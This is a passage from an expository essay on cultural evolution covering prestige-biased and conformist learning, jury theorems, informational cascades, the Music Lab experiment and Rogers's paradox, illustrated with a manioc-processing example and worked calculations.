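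Suppose the true standard deviation is 1 and evaluators start with an accurate idea of it. The table shows how k changes for a fairly precise exam and a less precise one.

| Evaluation | Weight on the exam, error 0.5 | Weight on the exam, error 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80% | 67% |
| 3rd | 74% | 50% |
| 5th | 73% | 37% |
| 8th | 72% | 11% |
| 10th | 72% | under 1% |

The boundary is w = σ_x/√3, or about 0.58 in this example, and below it the weight settles and good outsiders can still get in. Above it, evaluators eventually ignore the exam, and membership of the prestige class stops changing. In Skinner's simulations, prestigious candidates differed less from one another than the rest did, so evaluators stopped distinguishing among them first. Outsiders could then still enter, but very rarely. When the exam was even less precise, they could not enter at all.

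A precise enough exam prevents the freeze. So does having evaluators base their view of the class on its members' actual abilities, learned independently of earlier evaluations. Skinner notes that mixing in even a little of this knowledge keeps the weight from falling to zero. In the manioc village, the exam would be some sign of whether the food is safe. But the signs of slow cyanide poisoning are so unreliable and appear so late that the women might keep visiting the hearth their mothers visited, regardless of who cooks there now.

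People give weight to prestige when they evaluate work. Skinner cites an experiment at a computer-science conference in which one committee could see who had written each paper and another could not. Papers by well-known researchers or from prestigious institutions were 1.6 to 2.1 times as likely to win approval from the committee that saw the names as from the one that didn't. This doesn't show that the first committee judged worse, since famous authors may write papers whose merits a hurried reviewer would miss without seeing the names.

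### Comparing reputation with measured skill

The models show that deference can either track skill or diverge from it. To find out which happens in a real community, researchers have to measure skill without asking people for their opinions of it, which few have done.

The most careful attempt to answer this question is *A Noisy Signal* (Stibbard-Hawkes, Attenborough and Marlowe, 2018), which studied the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in northern Tanzania. It asked people to rank hunters they had recently lived with from best to worst, using photographs, and combined 67 of these rankings into a reputation score for each of 71 men. It also tested the men's aim with a bow, their strength in drawing it, their eyesight, and how many of 21 recorded animal calls they could recognise.

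Hunting success itself would have been nearly impossible to measure. Hadza men kill large game on no more than about 3 per cent of days. The Aché of Paraguay bring home game on 48 per cent of days. Even for them, Hill and Kintigh calculated that an observer would need 260 days of records to estimate a hunter's average catch to within 20 per cent (cited by Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues). A Hadza neighbour who judges hunters by their catches faces the same problem. He can't often watch their technique either, because most hunting trips are solitary.

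Reputation reflected skill. Men with better aim, a stronger draw and a wider knowledge of animal calls ranked higher. Together with age, these three measures accounted for 44 per cent of the variation in reputation. Eyesight made no significant difference.

The rankers also agreed with one another. When the researchers repeatedly split the rankings into two random halves, the halves gave very similar orders, with an average correlation of 0.89. After the researchers set aside the 27 men with the best and worst reputations, the halves still agreed closely about the other 44, at 0.85, but the tests explained little more than half as much of the variation in reputation as before, and only the strength of a man's draw still significantly predicted it. Some weakening is inevitable in a smaller group of more similar men. Still, a newcomer who heard the whole camp agree about two average hunters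 could reasonably end up more confident than the camp's knowledge justified.

Strength may also be linked with reputation because people partly infer hunting skill from a man's build, which is easy to see. In that case they would be using a first-order cue, and they would agree because they were looking at the same bodies. Aim and knowledge of animal calls are less visible, so their links with reputation in the full sample are better evidence that people had noticed real skill. None of the tests covered tracking or stealth, which might explain some of the remaining variation.

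Among the Tsimane of the Bolivian Amazon, the results depend on which skill and which form of prestige researchers measure. Reyes García, Molina and colleagues (2008) asked people to list the important men in their village and say why each was important. Jiménez and Mesoudi report that 72 per cent of the nominations went to men with formal positions, and only 2.5 per cent were for knowledge. The researchers counted nominations for personal qualities as prestige and compared them with the men's answers about whether each of 15 plants had medicinal uses. They found no significant link between prestige and either plant knowledge or age.

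This is weaker evidence against the theory than it looks. Asking who is important picks out men with power, whom others may or may not admire. The researchers also tested what each man knew by treating the most common answer as correct. That is better than asking people who they think is knowledgeable, but it would penalise an expert who knew something the majority didn't.

Reyes García and colleagues point to social change as an explanation. Leadership among the Tsimane has moved from shamans, who knew about healing, to men with schooling who can deal with outsiders. A second Tsimane study from 2008, by von Rueden and colleagues, fits this explanation. Good hunters received much more respect than poor ones, but schooling and fluent Spanish, not hunting ability, affected a man's influence over disputes at community meetings. Jiménez and Mesoudi, who summarise the study, do not explain how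 von Rueden and colleagues assessed hunting ability, so their summary does not establish a link between respect and measured skill.

Respect for hunters may have outlasted the importance of hunting. A young man who copied the most respected hunter might become an excellent hunter but still have little say in his village. He could tell who hunts well from the respect hunters receive, but that respect would be a poor guide to which skills are worth learning.

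Two studies in Fiji report a link between deference and skill, but they measured only perceived skill. Henrich and Henrich asked villagers to name a *yalewa vuku*, or wise woman, and found that the women they named were older and had more nominations as experts on medicinal plants. Both the naming and the nominations were villagers' opinions, so they would agree just as well if the wise women knew nothing about plants and everyone wrongly believed they did. In the other study, Henrich and Broesch asked people in three villages whom they would learn from about fishing, growing yams and medicinal plants. They measured a person's prestige in one subject by perceived success in another, so the study has the same limitation. In some comparisons, age predicted whom people chose more strongly for plants than for yams or fishing, perhaps because a catch of fish is easier to judge than a herbal cure.

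The Fijian research is more informative about whom people learn from. Henrich and Henrich asked women how they had learned the taboos on certain foods during pregnancy and breastfeeding. They had mostly learned from mothers, grandmothers and mothers-in-law, but almost a quarter also named a wise woman, and almost a third named elders. This suggests that learners start with people close to them and sometimes also consult a prestigious person. Jiménez and Mesoudi caution that the data don't show whether women turn to the wise woman later in life, as a two-stage theory of learning would require.

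A broader survey agrees with the Hadza result. Garfield and colleagues searched more than 1,000 ethnographic texts on leadership from 60 cultures and found support for a link between prestige and skill or knowledge, but little support for the idea that people preferentially copy the prestigious. This may be because earlier anthropologists weren't interested in who copied whom, but the lack of support is still awkward for the theory, which says that the purpose of prestige is copying.

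### A special bias or ordinary good sense?

Henrich and Gil-White infer a psychological adaptation, a tendency that evolved for this purpose, from evidence that people copy those whom others admire. The philosopher Azita Chellappoo objects that the same evidence would fit a goal-directed learner who wants to get something right, uses whatever information seems helpful, and treats other people's admiration as one clue among many. A commenter on Cognition and Culture's *Success or Prestige?* similarly asked in 2009 whether copying the successful and copying the prestigious were independent biases or "regularities following from rationality considerations".

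Several experiments that Jiménez and Mesoudi review support Chellappoo's view. Acerbi and Tehrani found that people liked a quotation no better when it carried a famous name than an invented one. Readers can decide for themselves whether they like a sentence, so they didn't need the name as a cue. Verpooten and Dewitte showed people portraits and told some of them the pictures came from the Museum of Modern Art in New York. The museum's name increased art experts' appreciation of the portraits but had little effect on laypeople. A goal-directed account can explain this if experts care more about judging art correctly, whereas a simple tendency to follow prestige should have affected both groups.

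Experiments with children are harder to interpret. Chudek and colleagues found that three- and four-year-olds tended to share the preferences of an adult whom bystanders had watched closely. But in a later experiment by Chudek and others, children aged two to seven saw adults perform both useful and pointless steps to get stickers out of a puzzle box. The children copied the pointless steps just as often when bystanders ignored the adult as when bystanders watched. If people had an evolved bias for coping with opaque practices, it ought to have appeared here. The result also gives Chellappoo little support, because the children were no more likely to copy an adult who had won five stickers than one who had won none.

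The best evidence for a dedicated bias comes from an experiment by Atkisson and colleagues, in which adults designed virtual arrowheads over three hunting seasons. Participants could see how long others had looked at each design, and in the third season they could also see how well the designers had scored. They then used both cues to a similar extent, although viewing time was unrelated to success and a goal-directed learner should have relied mainly on the scores. But they may have kept using viewing times out of habit after two seasons, and one season may have been too short for them to trust the scores.

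The two accounts overlap because Henrich and Gil-White also expect people to use prestige mainly when success is hard to see. Jiménez and Mesoudi propose an experiment that varies how closely prestige tracks success, to test whether people use prestige only when it is informative. This could separate the accounts if participants could find out that prestige had stopped tracking success. Outside the laboratory, someone choosing a manioc recipe usually can't find this out for decades, so she might copy the most admired cook for life even if she is entirely goal-directed.

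## When is the majority more likely to be right than one person?

A newcomer who follows the most common recipe among a hundred households, instead of copying the most admired cook, draws on many people's experience, so one cook's mistake can't mislead her. But she learns far less from the majority if each household copied a neighbour instead of testing its recipe.

### How conformity changes a population

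Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson published the standard model of conformist transmission in 1985. *Model 5*, a lesson in an online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, derives it from three demonstrators. There are two practices, A and B, and a share p of the population follows A. Each newcomer observes three people picked at random. If all three follow the same practice, she adopts it. If two follow A, she adopts A with probability 2/3 + D/3, and if only one does, with probability 1/3 − D/3. D is the strength of conformity. At D = 0 she copies without bias, and at D = 1 she always sides with the majority of her three. Weighting each case by how often it arises gives p', the share following A in the next generation:

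p' = p + D·p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

The factor 2p − 1 is positive when more than half the population follows A and negative when fewer than half do, so the more common practice always gains followers. The factor p(1 − p) makes the change small when nearly everyone already does the same thing.

If 60 per cent of people follow A and D is 1, the share rises by 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.048 in one generation, to 64.8 per cent. After six generations it reaches 99.8 per cent. If only 10 per cent follow A, the share changes by 0.1 × 0.9 × (−0.8) = −0.072 in one generation, to 2.8 per cent, and falls to about 0.2 per cent in the next.

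Conformity can protect an opaque practice from people who see no point in parts of it. Suppose nearly every household uses the long manioc recipe, but in each generation 5 per cent of the newcomers who learn it drop the resting step. Under random copying, the full recipe loses half its followers in about fourteen generations. Under full conformity, its share settles at 94 per cent, because a newcomer who sees one household skip the step usually sees two others keep it.

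However, even full conformity can't preserve the recipe if more than one newcomer in nine drops the step. More generally, *Norm reinforcement, not conformity or environmental factors, is predicted to sustain cultural variation* (2024) cites recent theory in which people's cognitive biases greatly reduce conformity's power to preserve traditions.

Conformity also works against a better practice that few people have found. While a practice is very rare, conformity multiplies its share by about 1 − D in each generation. If the practice's merits would otherwise increase its share by a fraction s each generation, it spreads only when (1 + s)(1 − D) is greater than 1. Under weak conformity (D = 0.1), s must be more than about 11 per cent. At D = 0.3 it must be more than about 43 per cent, and at D = 1 no advantage is enough. In a small village, the new practice might still reach a majority by chance,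 and conformity would then help it.

The case for following the majority assumes that the same practice is best for everyone. In *The Evolution of Facultative Conformity Based on Similarity* (2016), Efferson, Lalive and colleagues point out that conformity harms a learner whose best option differs from her demonstrators', since few of them will be using the option that suits her. A family that grows a harmless variety of manioc gains nothing from copying the precautions its neighbours take with toxic ones. Similarly, in a village whose conditions have just changed, few people may be using the practice that is now best.

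### More demonstrators and more recipes

With three demonstrators, conformity can raise a practice's share from 70 per cent to at most 78.4 per cent. A learner who copies the majority of seven would adopt it 87.4 per cent of the time. *Cultural evolution of conformity and anticonformity* (Denton, Ram and colleagues, 2020) revisits Boyd and Richerson's analysis to examine what else changes when learners observe more than three people. It includes anticonformity, which means adopting the more common practice with a probability below its share.

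Learners may choose the majority's practice more or less often than the demonstrators do, depending on the size of the majority. In an experiment with fruit flies, females watched others mate with males that researchers had coloured pink or green. When 60 per cent of these demonstrators chose one colour, the observers chose it more than 60 per cent of the time, but when 83 per cent did, the observers chose it less than 83 per cent of the time. With enough demonstrators, this mixture of responses can keep two practices in use indefinitely at unequal shares, even though neither is better. The three-demonstrator model can't produce that result.

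Strong anticonformity can prevent the population from settling. Learners favour a rare practice so heavily that it becomes common, then avoid it until it is rare again. With two practices, regular cycles can appear once learners observe five people, and chaotic changes once they observe ten. Denton and colleagues also found that conformity doesn't always preserve differences between groups when people migrate, although other researchers often claim that it does.

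*Polychotomous traits and evolution under conformity* (Denton, Liberman and Feldman, 2022) shows that under pure conformity, whichever practice is most common at the start takes over, regardless of how many people each learner observes or how many practices there are. With three or more practices, less than half of the population may follow the most common one at the start.

Conformity can spread an unsafe practice even when most people use a safe one. Suppose that in the manioc village, 40 households eat their manioc the same evening, 35 rest it for two days and 25 rest it for three. The 60 households that rest it are using a safe method. But if learners treat these as three separate recipes, eating it the same evening is the most common, and conformity spreads that unsafe recipe to everyone. If they distinguish only between resting and not resting, conformity spreads the safe practice instead.

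Resting time could also vary continuously. Some models assume that conformists then aim for the average. If half the village rests its manioc for two days and the other half not at all, conformists would choose one day, which nobody practises. *Conformity to popular, not average, opinions* (Denton, Feldman and Johannemann, 2026) instead defines conformity as a preference for clusters of common values. Under many conditions, its model fits data on human decisions better than averaging does.

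### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785, the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem about when a majority is likely to be right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) states it, the theorem concerns a choice between two alternatives, one of them correct. It assumes that everyone has the same chance of being right, that this chance is above one half, and that people's judgments are independent, so learning that one person is right doesn't change the chance that another is. Under these assumptions, the majority of an odd-numbered group becomes more likely to be right as the group grows, and its chance approaches certainty.

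If three people are each independently right 60 per cent of the time, their majority is right with probability 0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.648. The same calculation took a practice from 60 to 64.8 per cent of the population, because a fully conformist newcomer copies the majority of her three demonstrators. With eleven people the majority is right about 75 per cent of the time, and with 101 about 98 per cent. If all eleven make the same errors, their majority is right 60 per cent of the time, no more often than any one of them.

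Real groups fall somewhere in between, and keeping people apart doesn't make them independent. Jurors who never speak to one another still hear the same witnesses. People also share a language, a method or a noisy room, and anything that misleads one of them is likely to mislead others.

Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases, where each person is right 70 per cent of the time, and misleading in the rest, where each is right only 20 per cent of the time. Each person is still right 60 per cent of the time overall. A majority of eleven is right 74 per cent of the time, almost as often as under full independence. But the majority of an enormous crowd is right only 80 per cent of the time, because most members are wrong together when the evidence is misleading. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) prove a version of the theorem that allows for this, and conclude that "large crowds are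 fallible but better than small groups".

Larger groups do better only if, in most cases, people are right more often than not. That condition seems to fail for slow manioc poisoning, because the short recipe looks safe to those who try it. If each woman has only a 40 per cent chance of judging correctly, a majority of eleven is right about 25 per cent of the time, and the newcomer would do better to ask one woman at random. A practice's popularity can still be evidence that it works if it spread because households that followed it did better over generations, but that evidence comes from the practice's history, not from anyone's opinion of the recipe.

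### How a crowd can follow two people

Condorcet assumed that each voter judges independently. In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch studied what happens when people choose one after another and can see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. They showed that sensible people may soon stop using their private information, a situation they called an informational cascade.

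Suppose people choose between two options in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. Each person also has a private signal about which option is better, and each signal is right 60 per cent of the time. Anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced follows her own signal. The first person follows her signal. So does the second, because her signal either agrees with the first person's choice or balances it. If the first two choose differently, the third person is in the same position as the first. If they agree, she can infer two signals in favour of their option and has at most one against it, so she joins them whatever her own signal is. Her choice therefore reveals nothing about her signal, and everyone after her is in the same position as she was.

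The first two people are both right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 and both wrong with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. If they disagree, the next two people face the same odds. Therefore 0.16/(0.36 + 0.16), or about 31 per cent, of cascades settle on the worse option. By the tenth person, a cascade has begun 97 per cent of the time. So when 101 people choose in turn, about 69 per cent of them choose correctly on average, whereas the majority in a secret vote among the same people would choose correctly 98 per cent of the time.

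A wrong cascade can also break easily, because sensible people know how little evidence lies behind it. Two matching signals that are each right 60 per cent of the time multiply the odds in favour of an option by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If a later arrival has a contrary signal that is right 80 per cent of the time, it multiplies the odds against that option by 4, so she can reasonably go against a crowd of thousands.

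If copying a crowd saves effort, fewer people may bother to gather evidence. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (De Courson, Fitouchi and colleagues, 2020) starts from an earlier model by Curty and Marsili. Some people investigate and are right 52 per cent of the time. The rest have no information, and repeatedly adopt the majority view among eleven people picked at random. When followers are few, they do better than the investigators, because a majority of eleven investigators is right about 55 per cent of the time. Once the number of followers passes a critical point, they mostly copy one another, and the group can get stuck on either the right or the wrong answer. If everyone wants only accuracy, people keep switching to following until following is no more accurate than investigating.

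De Courson and colleagues then let followers choose whom to listen to by track record and popularity. With 98 per cent of the population following, accuracy fell to about 50 per cent, no better than guessing. People kept dropping whichever source had the worst recent record. Followers tended to be wrong together, whereas an investigator was often wrong alone, so people dropped many of the investigators, who were the only ones who knew anything. In a further version, followers could prefer unusual opinions, which are a sign that somebody has investigated. Investigators then gained enough of an audience to make up for their lower accuracy, and both groups could persist, but this coexistence collapsed when the question was too hard.

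### The Music Lab

In a study published in 2006, Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts tested the effect of showing people how popular songs were. They used a website where visitors could hear and download 48 songs by little-known bands. The 14,341 participants came mostly from a website popular with teenagers. Some saw only the names of the songs and bands. The researchers randomly assigned the others to one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every world started with no downloads, so the researchers could compare how popular the same songs became in each.

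Songs' success was more unequal in the worlds where participants could see download counts, and it varied more between those worlds. Both effects were stronger in a second experiment, where the site listed the songs in order of downloads instead of scattering them across a grid. One song, "Lockdown", ranked 26th among participants who saw no counts, but came first in one world with counts and 40th in another. Quality still mattered somewhat, since the songs people liked best without the counts rarely did badly and those they liked least rarely did well.

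The experiment measures a song's quality only by its popularity among people who couldn't see the counts, so the results can't show that a crowd got a factual question wrong. They do show that the most popular song in one world may owe much of its popularity to early chance.

Later work suggests that false popularity has limits. In 2008 Salganik and Watts reported an experiment in which they secretly reversed the ranking, so that the least popular songs appeared most popular. Most songs moved towards their false positions, but the very best ones recovered in the long run. In 2012 Coco Krumme and colleagues reanalysed the original data and found that the counts affected which songs people tried, but not whether they downloaded a song after hearing it. A listener can judge a song in three minutes, but someone who tries a manioc recipe can't tell so quickly whether it works, so the Music Lab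 experiments may understate how long a false reputation can last for an opaque practice.

The unequal results also don't require conformist transmission in Boyd and Richerson's sense. Jansson (2026), in *Modelling cultural evolution*, notes that random copying alone can generate pop charts with a few huge hits that nobody could predict. In his own example, each new guest chooses one of five restaurants, with the probability of choosing each proportional to (n + 1)^α, where n is the number of guests already there. At α = 1, which is random copying, the restaurants fill unevenly, but the busiest one changes during the evening. When α is above 1, guests favour busy restaurants disproportionately, and one comes to dominate even though none has better food in the model.

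Psychologists often use "conformity" more loosely. *Frequency of Behavior Witnessed and Conformity in an Everyday Social Context* (2014) describes the broad sense as any positive link between how common a behaviour is and how likely a person is to perform it. Random copying meets this definition, so evidence that people respond to popularity is much easier to find than evidence that they copy the majority more often than its share of the population would predict.

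### Does seeing other people's answers make a crowd worse?

In an experiment published in 2011, Jan Lorenz and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich, in groups of twelve, six questions with known answers about Swiss geography and crime. Each student estimated each answer five times and earned money for accuracy. Between estimates, students saw either none of the others' answers, only their average, or all of them.

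When students saw each other's answers, their estimates became more similar, but the group's collective estimate did not become reliably more accurate. The true figure also tended to end up nearer the edge of the group's range. The students still became more confident. An outsider would have been wrong to take their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Simon Farrell replied in the same year that social influence had helped the individual students. Both claims can be true. Suppose the right answer is 100 and two people guess 60 and 120, which average 90. After talking, they move to 80 and 100. The average is still 90, but each person is now 20 closer to the truth. The conversation helps a person who wants a good answer for herself, but not somebody who later polls the group and averages the replies.

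In a larger experiment, reported in 2017 by Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, 1,360 people revised their estimates online. When everyone had the same number of contacts, the group's average moved towards the truth, because accurate people tended to revise their answers less. When one person sat at the centre of the network, the average moved towards that person's estimate, which helped only if the estimate lay in the direction of the truth. Lorenz and colleagues' warning about confidence still stands, but these results count against the idea that any contact between people makes a crowd less accurate.

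### How much does another believer add?

Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks whether a novice choosing between two experts should side with the one who has more supporters. Goldman imagines a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are therefore exactly as reliable as he is, but a thousand of them give the novice no more reason to accept his view than he alone does.

He sets this out with probabilities. Let H be the claim in question, X the fact that one person believes it, and Y the fact that a second person does. On learning both facts, the novice should multiply her odds on H by

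[P(X given H) ÷ P(X given not-H)] × [P(Y given X and H) ÷ P(Y given X and not-H)].

The second bracket is the factor by which the second believer's agreement multiplies the odds. A blind follower agrees with X whether H is true or false, so the bracket equals 1 and the odds don't change. Someone who agrees with the guru only 80 or 40 per cent of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the guru is right or wrong. Goldman calls such a person a "non-discriminating reflector". In the cascade example, the first two people to agree each multiply the odds by 1.5, and everyone who joins after them leaves the odds unchanged.

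A second person's agreement adds evidence if she might have noticed the first person's mistake, either by running her own experiment or by hearing his reasons and looking for flaws in them. Goldman thinks a novice can often expect this of scientists, who criticise one another, and he accepts that near-unanimity among experts may be strong evidence. He denies that a modest majority settles a question, because the smaller group may be more reliable or more independent.

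The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that a novice who knows of no connection between two experts may assume there is none, and so may side with the majority until she learns otherwise. Goldman answered that people in the same field very often share teachers and influences, and that novices could know this. His answer seems right for most organised professions, but it is weaker when the believers come from places or traditions with little contact.

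David Coady raised a deeper objection in 2006, arguing that Goldman's principle is not true in general and offering a qualified defence of going by the numbers. Jennifer Lackey argued in 2013 that people who rely on someone else's word may still use their own judgment in deciding to trust that person and in watching for signs of error. Such followers can tell a novice something about their source even if they add no evidence about the claim itself. If twenty women had each compared two cooks' kitchens before choosing one to learn from, a newcomer could learn something from how many chose each cook, even if every pupil then copied her teacher's recipe without question. The newcomer would learn much less if most of the women had chosen a cook because she already had the most pupils.

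## How does the speed of environmental change decide whether following the majority helps?

Even a well-informed majority can be out of date. Suppose the best month for planting manioc depends on when the river floods. If the floods start to come earlier, most of the village may keep planting in the month that suited their parents, and a newcomer who copies them will make the same mistake. How often this happens depends on how fast the environment changes. Theorists began by asking whether copying benefits a population at all when knowledge can go out of date.

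### Rogers's paradox

In 1988 the anthropologist Alan Rogers modelled a population with two kinds of people. Individual learners always find the right practice, but the time, effort or danger involved reduces their net benefit by c. Copiers avoid this loss and adopt the practice of a random member of the previous generation. The environment changes between generations with probability u, and when it does, everything people learned before becomes useless. People who benefit more leave more children, who learn in the same way as their parents.

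Suppose the right practice brings a benefit of 1, learning it individually takes 0.3 off that benefit, and the floods shift in one generation in ten. An individual learner always ends up with 0.7. The first copier in a village of individual learners averages 0.9, because she is wrong only when the floods have just shifted. But copiers discover nothing themselves, and as they become more common, each is more likely to copy another copier, whose practice may date from before the last shift.

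| Share of people who copy | Copier's average payoff | Individual learner's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| 50% | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| 74% | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 0.70 |

The population settles where both kinds earn the same. Kendal, Giraldeau and Laland (2009), in *The evolution of social learning rules*, give a formula for that point. If copying is free and accurate, it reduces to

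share copying = (c − bu) ÷ (c(1 − u)),

where b is the value of the right practice. In the example this is 0.2/0.27, or about 74 per cent.

Everyone then averages 0.7, the same as if nobody copied. The average stays at 0.7 when change is slower, even if the floods shift only once in a hundred generations and about 98 per cent of people copy. Once the chance of a shift reaches 30 per cent, copying dies out because even the first copier gains nothing.

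Boyd and Richerson called this result paradoxical in 1995 because it seems to conflict with the common view that culture made our species successful. Kendal and colleagues think it is not inherently paradoxical. Rogers assumed that copiers choose whom to copy at random and that copying's only benefit is that it takes less effort than learning individually. Copiers therefore become more common until copying no longer has an advantage.

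### Copying first and checking afterwards

The average payoff can rise once people copy more selectively. *Model 19*, another lesson in the online tutorial on simulating cultural evolution, describes "critical learners", who copy first and turn to individual learning only if the copied practice fails. They out-compete both of Rogers's types, a result from Enquist and colleagues in 2007. If everyone in the flood example learned this way and always recognised a failure, they would lose 0.3 to individual learning only after a shift, and the average payoff would be 0.97.

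That figure depends on how often critical learners notice failure. If they noticed only one failure in ten, a population consisting only of critical learners would average about 0.51. Individual learners would do better and return, and the average would settle at 0.7 again. In this example, a population of critical learners has to notice about one failure in five just to match individual learners. A family that plants in the wrong month finds out at the harvest, but a manioc cook can't easily check the last step of her recipe, so Rogers's result is a more serious worry for her.

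Boyd and Richerson found that a population also does better on average than one of individual learners if people improve what they have copied and pass on the improvement.

### Three models of conformity

Conformity is also a form of selective copying, and theorists have disagreed about whether it survives in a changing world. In an early model by Boyd and Richerson, selection favoured conformity where environments differed from place to place. John Tooby objected that conformity strong enough to preserve differences between groups would also stop a newly useful practice from spreading after the environment changed. Henrich and Boyd (1998) responded in *The Evolution of Conformist Transmission and the Emergence of Between-Group Differences* with simulations of environments that vary in both time and space. Kendal and colleagues then studied change over time alone. In *Adaptive Social Learning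 Strategies in Temporally and Spatially Varying Environments*, Nakahashi, Wakano and Henrich (2012) built parallel models to compare the two kinds of variation.

| | Henrich and Boyd | Kendal and colleagues | Nakahashi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What varies | Groups live in one of two environments, which can change, and people migrate | A fixed fraction of what people know expires in each generation | Either the environment changes for everyone at once, or places differ permanently and people migrate |
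| Number of practices | Two | One useful type, or nothing useful | From two to infinitely many |
| Individual learning | Everyone can combine it with copying, and it is fallible | Specialists do it and always succeed, at a cost | In the main models, specialists do it and always succeed, at a cost |
| Conclusion about conformity | Selection favours it under a broader range of conditions than heavy reliance on social learning | It can replace individual learning if change is slow | Differences between places strongly favour it, but change over time favours it only in a narrow range |

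Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "change". In Kendal and colleagues' model, only part of people's knowledge expires in each generation, so most people can be right at any time. Suppose a tenth expires in each generation, copying is free and each learner sides with the majority of three people. Conformists can then do without individual learners, and about 83 per cent of them have a working practice. Their average payoff is 0.83, compared with 0.7 for individual learners.

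This arrangement is fragile. If fewer than two thirds of people have a working practice, the share keeps falling until nobody has one. If more than a ninth of knowledge becomes outdated in each generation, even full conformity can't sustain the practice without individual learners.

Knowledge can become outdated gradually, with a tenth lost in every generation, or all at once in one generation out of ten. The long-run average is the same either way for random copying, but the difference matters a great deal for conformity, because no majority is right just after all knowledge becomes outdated.

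### When everyone's knowledge expires at once

McElreath, Wallin and Fasolo (2012) explain in *The Evolutionary Rationality of Social Learning* that conformity beats random copying in any generation when more than half of the available demonstrators have the right practice. Just after a change that affects everyone, only the individual learners have the right practice.

Suppose 10 per cent of people learn individually and everyone else starts with the old practice. If the others copy at random, the new practice passes 50 per cent in the seventh generation. If they each adopt whichever practice most of three people follow, the new practice stops spreading at one sixth of the population, because conformity then removes followers as fast as individual learning adds them. With this kind of conformity, the new practice can reach a majority only if more than one person in nine learns individually.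 Tooby's objection is correct under these conditions, though the calculation ignores any deaths among people who keep the old practice.

Henrich and Boyd's assumptions are more favorable to conformity. Their model has only two practices, so the one that becomes right after a change may already have some followers, and everyone can do some individual learning. New practices also spread more easily when conformity is weaker. Kandler and Laland's *Tradeoffs between the strength of conformity and number of conformists in variable environments* reports that strong conformity goes with few conformists and weak conformity with many.

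In Nakahashi and colleagues' version, the environment changes at fixed intervals and never returns to an earlier state. If changes come often enough, only individual learners survive. Suppose individual learning reduces a person's fitness by a tenth and having the wrong practice reduces it by half. An individual learner's descendants lose 10 per cent in every generation, which leaves 53 per cent after six generations and 48 per cent after seven. The first copier's descendants lose half once, straight after the change, which leaves 50 per cent. Copying therefore can't spread if the environment changes every six generations or more often.

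With slower change, conformists survive only in a narrow range of conditions and always alongside individual learners. They do still worse when payoff-biased learners are present, because those learners can pick up a good new practice while it is still rare and conformists are unlikely to copy it.

Change over time also favors people who sometimes learn individually and sometimes copy. Growth multiplies across generations, so a bad generation does lasting damage. A family line that grows by half in one generation and shrinks by half in the next has lost a quarter of its members, even though its average growth factor is 1. Pure copiers risk a bad generation whenever the environment changes. McElreath and colleagues show that people who mix the two methods replace a population of specialists when the environment changes over time, but have no such advantage when it differs only from place to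 place.

### When places differ

If the best practice differs from place to place but never changes, most locals can keep using the right one indefinitely. Migrants bring in the wrong practices, and conformity filters them out.

Suppose 20 per cent of people move in each generation, and half of the migrants die because their practice doesn't suit their new home. The surviving migrants make up about 11 per cent of the adults whom the next generation can copy. A random copier therefore learns an unsuitable practice 11 per cent of the time, while a conformist who can identify the most common practice never does. Conformists have an unsuitable practice only when they move, so 10 per cent of them die from it each generation. In Nakahashi and colleagues' model, conformists replace everyone else if individual learning lowers fitness by more than that. If conformity also lowers fitness, they still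 take over completely as long as the reduction is below about 5 per cent.

Payoff-biased learners do very well when the environment changes over time, but here they never become established if comparing results takes more effort than conforming. Both methods identify the best local practice, so the extra effort brings no benefit.

Conformity also works better when there are more alternative practices. Suppose 40 per cent of people follow the right practice and each learner observes three people. A conformist adopts the right practice 35 per cent of the time if the other 60 per cent all follow one rival, but 45 per cent of the time if they are split evenly between three rivals, because the right practice is then the most common. Most of this benefit comes from going from two practices to four.

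Nakahashi and colleagues point out that mistakes in copying have much the same effect as migration, because they keep adding a few bad variants to a population that mostly has good ones. Conformity can therefore help even where nothing changes and nobody moves. Many real settings vary both from place to place and over time, and McElreath and colleagues found in simulations that a little migration between different places restores much of conformity's advantage in a changing environment.

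None of this helps people whose needs differ from their neighbours', the problem Efferson and colleagues raised. *The evolution of similarity-biased social learning* (Smaldino and Pérez Velilla, 2025) simulates two groups who live side by side but do best with different behaviours. Both conformity and payoff bias can then fail. Learners do better by copying people who share their marker of identity, such as dress or accent, if individual learning is unreliable and the marker is a good guide to what works for them. If the markers are less reliable, payoff bias can keep a disadvantaged group from benefiting in this way.

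### How a long calm can end in collapse

In the models so far, the environment changes at a steady rate. Whitehead and Richerson (2009), in *The evolution of conformist social learning can cause population collapse*, simulated environments dominated by "red noise", in which most of the variation comes from large but rare departures from normal. Earlier models had predicted either a lasting mix of copiers and individual learners or people who switch between the two methods. Under red noise, natural selection can instead eliminate individual learning.

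In the flood example, suppose 26 of 100 villagers are individual learners when a long calm begins. After a while everyone knows when to plant, but individual learners have a payoff 0.3 lower than copiers because they work it out for themselves. If payoffs add to a baseline of one child each, individual learners have 1.7 children for every 2 that copiers have. After twenty generations, only about one villager in a hundred is still an individual learner, and an accident could easily remove the last one, leaving nobody to discover the new planting month when the floods shift.

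In Whitehead and Richerson's simulations, conformity made a population more likely to lose individual learning, while a large population or individual learning that carried little penalty made the loss less likely. Once everyone was a social learner, the population would probably die out unless people copied successful demonstrators. Kendal and colleagues expect selection among copying rules to favour whichever rule can persist with the fewest individual learners. Such a rule could spread while the environment is stable and leave the population less able to survive later change.

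Jones (2009), in *Conformists may kill civilizations*, mentions the Maya of the eighth and ninth centuries and the Norse settlers of Greenland as possible cases. These examples illustrate the idea but don't test it. A society can collapse in a drought without having lost its experimenters, so a test would need evidence about how its people learned.

### Learning how much weight to give the majority

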